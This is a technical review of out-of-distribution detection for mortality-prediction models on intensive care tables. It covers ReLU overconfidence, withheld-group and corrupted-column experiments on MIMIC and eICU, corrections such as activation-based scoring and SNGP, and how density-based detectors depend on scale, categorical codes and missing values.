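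These proofs apply only as a value grows without bound, and they don't establish how far it must go before confidence rises. The theory therefore applies most directly to corrupted records, such as one listing a blood pH of 70, which no living patient can have. It does not cover diagnosis codes, which are either present or absent and have no extreme values. Ulmer and Cinà also left open whether it holds for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

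Some classifiers behave differently. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data. This happens because the networks' outputs are sums of bumps centred on the training points, and every bump fades to zero with distance.

Adjusting the confidence afterwards does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides the log-odds by a constant so that predicted risks better match observed frequencies. In a two-class model, this does not change the order of the novelty scores, so their AUROC stays the same.

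### The 2020 test on withheld groups

Ulmer and Cinà wanted to explain a failure already seen in models tested on real patient data. In the study that introduced the 588 columns, Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital on 21,139 ICU stays from MIMIC-III and, separately, on 38,072 from eICU. About 13% of patients died in each dataset. They used 70% of the stays for training and 15% each for tuning and testing.

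The study compared logistic regression, a plain neural network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and several kinds of ensemble. For comparison, it also included two density-based detectors: an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), which describes the data with a normal distribution that varies mainly along a few directions, here 15.

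Bayes by Backprop predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU, while all the other prediction models reached at least 0.82.

The researchers then withheld one group of patients at a time from training and checked whether the novelty scores could separate it from the rest. Medical professionals helped to choose the groups, which were meant to mimic changes in population, admission policy and disease. For MIMIC-III they were:

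| Withheld group | Size relative to the full training set | Columns with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Elective admissions | 13.4% | 64.5% |
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 86.6% | 59.4% |
| Acute or unspecified kidney failure | 20.2% | 57.1% |
| Hypertension with complications | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Black patients | 9.5% | 50.5% |
| Epilepsy or convulsions | 4.6% | 40.5% |
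| Thyroid disorders | 8.2% | 39.1% |
| White patients | 71.2% | 33.0% |
| Women | 45.0% | 31.5% |
| Men | 55.0% | 29.9% |

None of the methods, including the autoencoder and PPCA, worked on any group except the newborns. The results were no better in eICU, which had too few suitable newborns to include. The detectors could not separate elective admissions in eICU from the other patients, even though the two groups differed in 81.3% of columns, more than the newborns did in MIMIC-III.

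The ReLU argument doesn't explain these failures, because the values of a patient with a thyroid disorder are not ten standard deviations from the average. Overlap between the groups is one likely cause. Confidence also depends only on the predicted risk, so a single network gives the same score to any two patients with a predicted risk of 20%, however different their records are.

Confidence-based scores did much worse than density-based ones on elective admissions in MIMIC-III, possibly because patients who come in for planned surgery are often at lower risk than emergency patients. If a model trained without elective patients gives a typical one a 4% risk and a typical emergency patient 13%, their novelty scores are 0.04 and 0.13. The elective patients then get lower novelty scores than the emergency patients, even though the model never saw elective patients in training, and the AUROC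 falls below 0.5.

In another test, Ulmer and colleagues treated all of eICU as OOD for models trained on MIMIC-III, and vice versa. The autoencoder and PPCA did best in both directions. Bayes by Backprop and one type of ensemble also did fairly well when trained on MIMIC-III, but not when trained on eICU. The researchers attributed these successes to peculiarities of the training data and of the weights the models happened to learn.

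### Multiplying a single column

The theory's prediction is clearest for corrupted records. Ulmer and colleagues compared the original test rows with copies in which they had multiplied one column by a factor of 10 to 10,000, and repeated this for a hundred randomly chosen columns per model and factor. As the factor grew, the AUROC of most confidence-based scores fell to well below 0.5, whereas a useful detector's AUROC should rise because larger errors should be easier to detect.

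Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2023 benchmark with newer data and two more modern kinds of network. A ResNet has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. A transformer uses attention, a mechanism that lets the weight of one column depend on the values of others. The table shows AUROCs on eICU, averaged over a hundred columns and five training runs:

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
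|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, plain network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Maximum probability, ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| Maximum probability, transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Distance in an inner layer, plain network | 0.685 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |

The plain network's scores fall more slowly than in the one-column example, where they reached 0.16 at a factor of 10. This is probably because one column among hundreds has less influence. The pattern was the same on MIMIC-IV, with AUROCs of 0.457, 0.317 and 0.218. Temperature scaling made almost no difference, as expected. None of the detectors in the table exceeds 0.90, perhaps because multiplying a value of zero leaves it at zero.

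Reversing the score, so that high confidence counts as a warning, would turn the AUROC of 0.142 into 0.858 for this kind of error. But the detector would then flag the patients who are most clearly going to survive and miss any unfamiliar patient with a risk close to 50%.

The distance score in the fourth row and the maximum probability in the first come from the same plain network. The network's inner layer evidently contains information about how unusual a patient's record is that the final probability does not show.

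### Attempts to repair confidence

**Making ensemble members disagree.** The 2020 study included an anchored ensemble, which is designed for diversity. Each network gets its own random set of weights as an anchor, and training penalises it for moving away from them. The networks should still agree where there are many patients, but differ elsewhere. This was one of the few prediction models whose detection did not collapse when Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a column. It predicted death slightly less well than the ordinary ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.847 on MIMIC-III, and like the others it failed on the withheld groups. Detection with Bayes by Backprop also did not collapse on corrupted columns, but Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied because it had not learned the task properly.

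The transformer's AUROC in the table rises with the size of the error, as it should. The ReLU proof does not apply to this network because attention makes it more than a piecewise linear function. But at a factor of 10, its maximum probability was hardly better than guessing, and at 1,000 it was still much worse than the distance score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also plotted the confidence of a transformer trained on two-dimensional toy data. Confidence fell in some directions away from the data and rose in others, so they concluded that transformers reduce the problem but do not remove it.

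The 2023 paper *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* adds an extra class to the ones the model is meant to predict. It includes a proof that, in ReLU networks, this class scores higher than the original ones on inputs far from the training data.

**Measuring extreme activations.** In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà keep the network as it is and correct the novelty score. If the confidence of a network with a linear last layer approaches certainty as an input grows, at least one unit in the layer before it must grow without limit. The researchers therefore add a term for unusually large activations:

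new score = f(x) + λ · ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖₂

Here f(x) is the original novelty score and h(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. The threshold τ is 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of activations among ID patients held back for tuning, so the added term is zero or small for most ordinary patients. The weight λ makes the two terms equal on average among the held-back patients. If f averages 0.1 and the excess activation averages 0.002, then λ is 50, and a corrupted row with an excess of 3 gets 150 added to its score, which easily outweighs any false confidence.

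On eICU, again with one column multiplied, the correction had these effects on AUROC:

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, ResNet | 0.479 → 0.695 | 0.306 → 0.873 | 0.132 → 0.936 |
| Maximum probability, transformer | 0.517 → 0.525 | 0.561 → 0.583 | 0.717 → 0.735 |
| Distance in an inner layer, ResNet | 0.778 → 0.776 | 0.917 → 0.918 | 0.936 → 0.936 |

The correction makes the ResNet's maximum probability usable, but the distance score does as well or better without it. Two older methods helped less. ReAct caps large activations before computing the score, and it reached 0.761 on the same ResNet at a factor of 1,000. The researchers object that capping discards useful information. LogitNorm trains the network with outputs of a fixed overall size. A plain network trained this way reached 0.646 with its maximum probability, and 0.899 with the correction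 added.

The correction also helped when one of the two databases served as OOD data for a network trained on the other. It raised all the scores above 0.5, with larger gains for networks trained on the single-hospital MIMIC-IV data. But it can do little for patients whose individual values are ordinary. Such values cause no extreme activations, so the added term stays near zero and the original score barely changes.

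Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, compared an ensemble of eight transformers with a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which estimates epistemic uncertainty directly. SNGP replaces the usual output layer with one whose variance grows with distance from the training data. It also restricts the hidden layers so that patients whose inputs are far apart stay far apart inside the network.

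Both methods predicted death in MIMIC-III equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.86. To test detection, the researchers replaced some or all of a patient's entries with either random numbers or entries from other patients. In the second case, each entry was realistic, but the combination might not be. The threshold flagged 30% of unaltered test patients.

| Method | Missed patients with random entries | Missed patients with swapped entries |
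|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.6% | 33.7% |
| SNGP | 0.6% | 22.3% |

The ensemble missed even some patients whose records were more than half random numbers. SNGP did better on both tests, but it did not fully guarantee that distances were preserved. The researchers used ordinary attention layers because they knew of no widely accepted kind that preserves distances, and their transformers averaged each patient's entries into a summary, which can lose differences between patients.

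Lindenmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the altered records may contain combinations no real patient would have, so their relevance to practice is unknown. A hospital using this threshold would get warnings for nearly a third of its ordinary patients, and SNGP would still miss more than a fifth of records with swapped entries.

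## Density and distance when records mix numbers, categories and gaps

The distance scores and autoencoders that handled corrupted columns best are best suited to complete rows of continuous measurements. Hospital records also contain codes, counts and missing values, and how researchers turn these into numbers can change which patients a detector flags.

### How the detectors score a row

Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose researchers rescale both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One patient has both values 2 standard deviations above average, and another has creatinine 2 above and urea 2 below. Both patients are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but the second combination is much rarer.

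The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ lists the column means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair. For two rescaled values a and b with a correlation of 0.8, the formula becomes (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36. This gives 4.4 for the first patient and 40 for the second. The benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues includes a version that fits a normal distribution to a prediction model's inner-layer activations for each outcome class and measures the distance to those distributions.

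PPCA, one of the density-based detectors in the 2020 test, assumes that each patient's row x comes from a few hidden numbers z, as x = Wz + μ + noise. Rows then follow a normal distribution with a simplified covariance matrix, and the novelty score is −log p(x). Only the squared distance in that score varies between patients, so PPCA ranks them by a Mahalanobis distance with fewer parameters to estimate. With one hidden number, the two kidney patients again have squared distances of 4.4 and 40.

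An autoencoder's score is the squared error ‖x − g(f(x))‖², where f compresses the row and g rebuilds it. Kasieczka, Mastrandea and colleagues (2022) explain in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, a paper on searching for new particles, that a network with limited capacity does best on average if it uses that capacity on common records. The error is therefore a rough stand-in for low density. The simplest autoencoder for the kidney example keeps one number, the position along the line on which both values rise together. It rebuilds the first patient perfectly and the second with an error of 8. It also perfectly rebuilds a record with both values at 20, although PPCA gives that record a squared distance of 444.

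A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single compressed point with a normal distribution q(z | x), and its decoder outputs a distribution for the row. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second lowers the total as the compressed distribution moves further from a fixed standard one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their sum is a lower bound on log p(x), which researchers can use as a novelty score. Zadorozhny and colleagues used only the reconstruction error, so their VAE scored patients much as a plain autoencoder does.

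A normalizing flow computes the density exactly. It learns an invertible function f that turns the training rows into a standard normal distribution, and then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the density of the transformed row. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a patient's distance from the nearest training patients (five of them in the Amsterdam study) with the distances among those neighbours. A patient who is 0.5 away from neighbours that are typically 0.1 apart scores roughly 5, while one who is 1 away from neighbours that are 1 apart scores roughly 1, despite being further from them. LOF therefore suits small, scattered groups of rare patients.

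The methods make different demands on the data:

| Detector | Kind of column | Many columns | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Continuous, roughly normal | 588 columns need 173,166 variances and covariances | Must well exceed the number of columns |
| PPCA | Continuous, with straight-line relations | Copes well; 15 directions in 588 columns need about 8,700 parameters | Fewer than a full covariance matrix needs |
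| Autoencoder, VAE | Usually continuous, because of the squared error | Cope well, because they compress | Enough to train a network |
| Normalizing flow | Continuous only | Cannot compress, because f must be invertible | Enough to train a large network |
| LOF | Any, if distances between rows mean something | Neighbours become hard to tell from strangers | Slow and memory-hungry when large; a rare group needs more members than the number of neighbours |

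Kernel density estimators, an older option, place a small bump on every training patient and add the bumps up. Zadorozhny and colleagues note that these estimators work very well with few columns but get exponentially worse as columns are added.

### The same creatinine on two scales

Most of these methods assume that a low density means an unusual patient. But the density of a continuous value depends on the scale.

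Suppose that the natural logarithm of creatinine, measured in mg/dL, is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. One patient has a creatinine of 0.2, which can happen in people with very little muscle. Another has 4.0, a sign of serious kidney trouble. Moving from the log scale to the raw scale divides the density by x:

| | 0.2 mg/dL | 4.0 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| ln x | −1.61 | 1.39 |
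| Standard deviations from the mean | −2.68 | 2.31 |
| Density on the log scale | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Density on the raw scale | 0.018 / 0.2 = 0.091 | 0.046 / 4.0 = 0.012 |

The density at 4.0 mg/dL is 2.5 times the density at 0.2 on the log scale, but only one-eighth of it on the raw scale. Converting to the raw scale divides the density by x because a small step on the log scale covers twenty times as many mg/dL at 4.0 as at 0.2, which spreads the same probability more thinly. Neither model is wrong, since both describe the same population, but a detector that can flag only one of the two patients will pick the frail one on the log scale and the one with kidney trouble on the raw scale.

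Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turned this kind of example into a general argument. They start from a principle: given unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on a case should not change when somebody rewrites the inputs in a continuous and reversible way, because the information is the same. Density violates the principle. If f rewrites the inputs, then

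p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

so density falls wherever f spreads records apart and rises wherever it pushes them together.

Converting creatinine to percentiles, an ordinary preprocessing step, gives every value a density of exactly 1, so density no longer shows which patients are more novel than others. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to many columns by converting each column to its percentile among records with the same values in the columns before it.

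They also show that a suitable f can produce any ranking. Given any positive score s(x), bounded away from zero, f replaces the last column with the integral of p/s over that column, up to its present value. The slope of the new column with respect to the old one is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by this slope gives the new density, s(x). Even if the rewritten data must follow a standard distribution, such as a normal one, with two or more columns one can still swap the densities of a typical and an atypical row without changing the overall distribution.

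These constructions are deliberately contrived, and nobody prepares a laboratory table that way. They prove that bad representations exist, but not that the usual one is bad. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design inputs to defeat a detector, but point out that inputs often come from systems nobody fully understands. In a hospital, the ordinary choice between a raw and a log scale is enough to change the result.

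Kasieczka and colleagues tested how non-linear changes to the data affect trained detectors. Their ordinary data had two independent columns with a mean of 0, and their anomalies had a mean of 1 in both. An autoencoder and a flow separated them reasonably well. Both detectors failed after a conversion to percentiles, and after another non-linear change they scored the anomalies as more ordinary than the ordinary data. The autoencoder was affected even though it never computes a density. The researchers call these examples contrived. The effect was smaller with realistic particle data, but they did not consider it negligible. Linear changes, including the usual rescaling by mean and standard deviation, do not change the density ranking.

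### Ways around the choice of scale

A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because both densities contain the same slope, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a mixed sample from a purely ordinary one, and it performed equally well on every scale. The membership models used in external validation also estimate such a ratio, so replacing them with an autoencoder, as in the heart-valve study, brings back a dependence on scale.

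However, someone has to specify the second distribution. Suppose the log creatinine of unfamiliar patients also has a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 1.2. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is then 7.4 at 0.2 mg/dL and 3.7 at 4.0 mg/dL, on either scale, so the low value is more suspicious. If unfamiliar patients instead tend to have kidney disease, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the ratios are 0.003 and 11.7, and the high value is more suspicious.

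Another way to avoid the problem is to use probabilities of ranges. On both scales, about 0.4% of patients have a creatinine below 0.2 and 1.0% have one above 4.0. But someone has to choose the ranges, and with 56 columns there is no obvious equivalent of "this high or higher".

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) avoids the second distribution by using a gradient to measure how much the model's parameters would change if it took a training step on the new record. Rewriting the inputs adds a term to log p(x) that doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the term vanishes from the gradient. On images, this method beat the older typicality test, described below, for most combinations of model and dataset. It is not yet known whether it would do as well on hospital tables.

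*Perfect Density Models* concludes that prior knowledge should be stated openly, which is feasible for creatinine. A doctor who worries about a doubling, whether from 0.5 to 1 or from 2 to 4, has a reason to use the log scale. No amount of training data could replace this clinical judgement about which patients are unusual.

### Codes do not lie at a distance from one another

Distances treat a yes/no code as a number, 1 or 0, and this produces absurd results when the code is rare. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a certain diagnosis code. The column's mean is 0.001 and its variance is 0.001 × 0.999. After rescaling, a patient with the code gets a squared distance from that column alone of

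(1 − 0.001)² / (0.001 × 0.999) = 999.

If a row also has 49 independent continuous measurements, together they contribute about 49. A single measurement would have to lie nearly 32 standard deviations from the average to match the code. With a hundred such codes, occurring independently, about 10% of patients have at least one, and those patients fill the top tenth of the novelty ranking almost regardless of their blood values. An autoencoder trained on rescaled columns has the same problem, because it rarely learns to reconstruct a code that hardly appears in the training data.

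When scored by its probability, a code that occurs in 0.1% of patients adds a surprise of −ln 0.001 = 6.9 to the score, whereas a normal distribution would add half the squared distance, or about 500. Among ordinary patients, the 49 continuous columns make the score vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so 6.9 points are noticeable without outweighing the other columns.

Continuous models such as flows cannot use this probability directly, so researchers sometimes add random noise to spread a discrete value over an interval. For example, a pixel with brightness 100 becomes a random number between 100 and 101. This works for images because brightness values have a natural order, but Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that the method does not apply to categories without one.

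Suppose a table codes surgery as 1, burns as 2 and cardiology as 3, and nearly all training patients came in equal numbers from surgery and cardiology. A normal distribution fitted to this column peaks near 2, so burns patients look the most familiar even though the training data contain hardly any of them. Swapping the codes for burns and cardiology makes burns patients look the least familiar. A normalizing flow can in principle learn the low density at 2, but it still has to learn it from an arbitrary ordering of the departments.

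Giving each department its own yes/no column removes the false order but brings back the rare-code problem, whose size now depends on the noise. The average squared distance of the 0.1% code falls from 999 to about 13 with noise spread evenly over a width of 1, but only to about 545 with a width of 0.1, and nothing about the patients justifies choosing one width over the other.

Even exact probabilities depend on how finely the hospital codes diagnoses. If 4% of patients have a single code for pneumonia, the code's surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.2. If the hospital instead divides pneumonia by cause into 40 equally common codes, each code's surprise is −ln 0.001 = 6.9 for the same patients. Le Lan and Dinh also observe that, in discrete data generally, the choice of categories can determine whether similar cases count as identical or different.

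### A gap can look like an average patient

Filling gaps with the column mean, as in the row of the man with pneumonia, lowers a record's distance, whereas a rare code raises it. With the same 49 independent continuous columns, a complete, typical record has a squared distance of about 49. If staff measured only 9 of the values, the 40 filled-in values add nothing. Even if all 9 measured values lie 2 standard deviations from the average, the squared distance is only 9 × 4 = 36. A detector would score this patient as more familiar than a typical one with complete records.

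When columns are correlated, filling a gap with the mean can also make a record look more unusual. A patient whose creatinine is 2 standard deviations above average would normally have high urea too. If urea wasn't measured and the mean is used instead, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4 / 0.36 = 11.1, assuming a correlation of 0.8. Creatinine alone would have given 4. The increase comes from the unusual combination of high creatinine and average urea, which the filling created.

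Filling gaps with the mean also harms the training of a flow. If 80% of patients have no troponin result, at least 80% of the values in the filled column are identical. The model can raise its training score without limit by concentrating more and more density on that single value. Every patient without a troponin result then receives a very high density, which can outweigh the rest of the row. Researchers usually add noise during training to prevent this, and the width of the noise again affects the score.

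### A separate likelihood for each column

Nazabal, Olmos and colleagues (2018), in *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs*, designed a model for tables with both problems. Their HI-VAE (heterogeneous-incomplete VAE) gives each column a distribution that matches its type:

| Type | Example from hospital data | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Any real number | Base excess in the blood | Normal |
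| Positive number | Creatinine | Log-normal |
| Count | Number of heart rate measurements | Poisson |
| Unordered category | Department | A probability for each category |
| Ordered category | Cough reflex: weak, reasonable, normal | Thresholds along a line |

The encoder takes the row, with zeros in place of the gaps, and outputs a cluster assignment and a short list of hidden numbers. One shared network expands those numbers into an intermediate version of the whole row, which lets the model learn relations between columns. A small separate network for each column then outputs the parameters of that column's distribution, such as the Poisson rate for a count. The model adds up the log-probabilities of only the measured values and subtracts the usual VAE penalty, so a filled gap never counts as evidence that a patient is ordinary. *A Variational Autoencoder for Heterogeneous Temporal and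 Longitudinal Data* (2022) handles data types and gaps the same way for repeated measurements.

During shared training, a column with large values can dominate the others, so Nazabal and colleagues normalise numerical columns at the input and reverse the step at the output. On a census table with 20% of entries removed at random, this cut the error in filling in the missing numbers from 0.210 to 0.106. On a table of credit records, training without normalisation produced infinite values.

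Scoring only the measured values creates a new difficulty with units. A creatinine of 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. Since one µmol/L is a much narrower interval, the density at any value is 88.4 times smaller in the new unit, and its logarithm falls by ln 88.4 = 4.48. If every patient has a creatinine result, all scores shift equally and the ranking survives. Otherwise it can change:

| | Log density with mg/dL | Log density with µmol/L |
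|---|---|---|
| Patient with a creatinine result | −10.0 | −14.5 |
| Patient without one | −12.0 | −12.0 |

The patient without a result is more novel than the patient with one when the units are mg/dL, but less novel when they are µmol/L. HI-VAE's normalisation does not prevent this, because the model converts its output distribution back to the original units.

Rescaling every column to a standard deviation of 1 would remove the effect of units, but patients with few tests would still tend to get lower novelty scores. Each normally distributed value would add 1.42 on average to the novelty score, −log p(x), so a patient with 40 results would score about 57 and a patient with 10 about 14. Sicker patients tend to have fuller records, so they would look more novel just because they had more tests. On a raw scale, some columns have the opposite effect. If blood pH has a standard deviation of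 0.05, each measured pH lowers the score by 1.6 on average, so testing it makes a patient look more familiar. One simple correction is to subtract each measured column's average contribution among training patients. The constants from the units then cancel, and an extra test no longer changes the expected score.

HI-VAE also assumes that values go missing completely at random, which is false in hospitals because staff choose whom to test. The model scores only the results that exist and assigns no probability to the pattern of gaps, so it cannot flag an apparently healthy patient for having had an unusual selection of tests. Nazabal and colleagues tested it on six public tables for filling in missing values and for classification, but not as a detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later included it in their benchmark, where it was far worse than a plain autoencoder at detecting patients from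 the other database.

### When deep density models prefer the wrong images

Much of the distrust of density-based detectors goes back to *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018). They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured how many bits per pixel value the model needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, needed only 2.39. A density-based detector would therefore have rated the house numbers as more familiar than the unseen CIFAR-10 photographs.

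The same thing happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothes, which gave a higher density to handwritten digits. It also happened with VAEs and with models that predict images pixel by pixel. But in the reverse case, a flow trained on house numbers gave the photographs of animals a lower density, as it should.

The problem's severity varies widely with the pair of training and OOD datasets. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), a VAE trained on images of clothes had an AUROC of 0.165 when the OOD images were digits and 0.998 when they were house numbers. The paper's method raised the AUROC for digits to 0.909. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced the problem in diffusion models, a modern type of image generator.

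Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term in the flow's formula, because it was clearly higher for the house numbers. But flows with a constant volume term also failed. For those flows, the researchers traced the difference to the means and variances of the data and the curvature of the model. The effect of variance is easy to reproduce in tabular data. If a model learns 49 independent columns with a standard deviation of 1, and an OOD group has the same means but a standard deviation of 0.5, the squared distance from the mean averages 49 among ID patients and about 12 in the OOD group. The whole OOD group is near the peak of the density, and the AUROC is practically 0.

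Dauncey and colleagues also report that images that compress well tend to have the highest densities, above all single-colour images. The closest equivalent in a hospital table is a row made up mostly of column means.

A typicality test tries to catch such cases by flagging densities that are too high as well as too low. Its score is |log p(x) − average log p|. Real patients with 49 independent measurements almost never have 49 average values at once, so the test would flag both the narrow OOD group and the patient with 40 filled gaps. Le Lan and Dinh show that the test, like plain density, depends on the scale used. In Dauncey and colleagues' tests, describing 20 photographs by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue changed the number of bits needed to encode them by between 0.18 and 1.76 per pixel value, compared with a gap of 1.07 between the animals and the house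 numbers.

### Are tables less prone to this failure?

Zadorozhny and colleagues' flow did well on Amsterdam patients. They suggested that images are more prone to the failure than tables because neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated, but they did not test this hypothesis.

There are reasons to think this is partly right. A flow can predict most pixels from their neighbours, so smoothness strongly affects an image's density whatever the picture shows, and tables have no such neighbourhoods. Tables also have far fewer dimensions. One of these photographs has 3,072 pixel values, compared with 56 columns in the Amsterdam data, and Dauncey and colleagues note that volume effects can grow exponentially with dimension. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the failure to training, which picks one of many density models that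 fit the data about equally well but disagree elsewhere. It acknowledges that simple models of data with few dimensions may be more reliable.

The lack of pixels may make this failure rarer in tables, but does not rule it out. The failure can occur in a single column, as in the creatinine example, and without any correlation, as in the variance example. Some hospital tables also have strong local structure. Many of the 588 columns built by Ulmer and colleagues, for example, are near duplicates because their time windows overlap. In the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a flow trained on MIMIC-IV patients from one ICU gave patients from the other ICUs lower novelty scores on average than patients from its own, with an AUROC of 0.32.

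One response from image research is to model learned representations instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) passes each image through an already trained encoder and fits a diffusion model to the encoder's output. This may well produce a more meaningful scale, but Le Lan and Dinh's argument still applies, because the density now depends on the choice of encoder, just as it depended on the choice of a log scale for creatinine.

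### Newer models of mixed tables

Generative models for tables have improved considerably since HI-VAE, mostly to produce artificial data. TabDDPM combines one diffusion process for numbers with another for categories. TabDiff and CDTD also learn how quickly to add noise to different features. Mueller, Gruber and Fok (2026) observe that researchers can adapt most such models to train on tables with gaps, but that none can generate a gap in a numerical column without modification.

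Their own model, TabCascade, treats a numerical column as a mixture of exact values and a continuous range. For a drug dose that is zero in a share π of patients, the distribution is

p(x) = π · δ₀(x) + (1 − π) · p_cont(x),

where δ₀ places all its probability on exactly zero and p_cont describes the doses that patients did receive. TabCascade generates a row in two stages. The first produces all the categories, together with a coarse label for each number, such as "missing", "zero" or a rough range. The second fills in a precise number only where the label calls for one.

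The first stage would be useful to a detector because it gives the pattern of gaps its own probability. A patient with an implausible set of tests could stand out, which HI-VAE does not allow, and a spike at zero would no longer attract unlimited density. Measurement units would still matter in the second stage, because patients with more numerical values would still contribute more continuous densities. Mueller and colleagues also confirm that features compete in training. When they gave the categorical columns more weight in CDTD, its artificial rows became more realistic. A novelty score that adds up all columns raises the same question of how much weight to give each type.

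The main results reported for TabCascade concern how realistic its artificial rows are. Its "detection score", which improved by 51.9%, measures how hard it is to tell those rows from real ones, not how well the model detects unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' 2023 benchmark included none of these diffusion models. Realistic output is weak evidence that a model would pass such a test, since the flow model that assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to images of animals also generated good images.

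## Why the best detector differs from one dataset to another

Two studies of normalizing flows on intensive care tables reached very different results. Zadorozhny and colleagues found in 2021, in tests on Amsterdam patients, that a flow separated several unfamiliar groups almost completely. In the 2023 benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a flow distinguished two American databases perfectly in one test and did worse than chance in another. Zadorozhny and colleagues attribute their flow's success partly to the small number of categories in their data, but their evidence is weak, and the size of the tables fits the results at least as well.

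### Six detectors on Amsterdam patients

The Amsterdam study compares an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE), PPCA, a flow, the local outlier factor (LOF) and deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). DUE works much like SNGP and uses the standard deviation of its prediction as the novelty score. The researchers left out ordinary confidence scores because of the failures Ulmer and colleagues had reported.

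They trained every detector on 70% of the eligible rows and used 15% for tuning. They then compared the novelty scores of the remaining 15% with those of groups that their criteria excluded:

| Group counted as OOD | Number | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients some days before discharge | Fewer the longer before discharge | AUROC rose with the number of days for every detector except DUE; the flow was nearly perfect at 4 to 5 days |
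| On a ventilator | 15,374 | Most detectors gave higher scores than to ID patients; the flow's scores overlapped least |
| On continuous blood filtration for kidney failure | 1,610 | Same pattern |
| Given norepinephrine | 774 | Flow as high as 0.97 to 0.98 on the medication tests |
| Given enoximone | 57 | See norepinephrine |
| Moved to another hospital's intensive or critical care unit | 245 | Harder to detect than deaths for most detectors |
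| Moved elsewhere in another hospital | 456 | Same pattern |
| Died in the ICU, autopsy | 4 | Flow performed poorly |
| Died in the ICU, no autopsy | 6 | Easier than transfers for most detectors |
| Confirmed COVID-19 | 130 | Autoencoder, VAE and PPCA above 0.70; flow above 0.90 |
| Suspected COVID-19 | 140 | Flow above 0.90 |

Most of these OOD groups are also sicker than the patients they are compared with. Eligible patients breathe without a ventilator, and in the discharge tests they are about to leave the ICU. Norepinephrine raises dangerously low blood pressure, and enoximone supports a failing heart. A detector can therefore do well here by detecting severe illness. Using an ordinary severity score as the novelty score would test this. If its AUROC were similar, the more complicated detectors would have added little.

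The ventilator test is probably easier than it sounds. None of the 56 columns directly records ventilation, but they include the oxygen concentration of the inhaled air, a sedation score and the volume of each breath, which ventilators measure routinely. Patients who breathe unaided will often have no breath volume recorded. If the researchers filled such gaps with a constant, the flow could concentrate density on that value, as in the troponin example, and assign a very low likelihood to almost any real measurement. This could explain part of the flow's lead over the other detectors, even if it is no better than they are at recognising new kinds of patient in general.

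The COVID-19 result also has several possible explanations. The records come from the same ICU but through a separate project, the Dutch Data Warehouse, which combined data on critically ill COVID-19 patients from many hospitals. These patients often needed a ventilator, and the ID data exclude ventilated patients. The flow may therefore have responded to the disease, to the ventilator or to a change in how the data were recorded. Scores for ventilated patients with other viral pneumonias, ideally from before 2020, would help distinguish these explanations.

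### The benchmark on eICU and MIMIC-IV

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the same six detectors plus HI-VAE, the VAE designed for mixed and incomplete tables. They also tested 17 post-hoc detectors, each on a plain network, a ResNet and a transformer, for a total of 58 combinations. The networks predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in the ICU. After cleaning, the data contained 54,826 eICU patients, of whom 6.8% died, and 18,180 MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 12.6% died.

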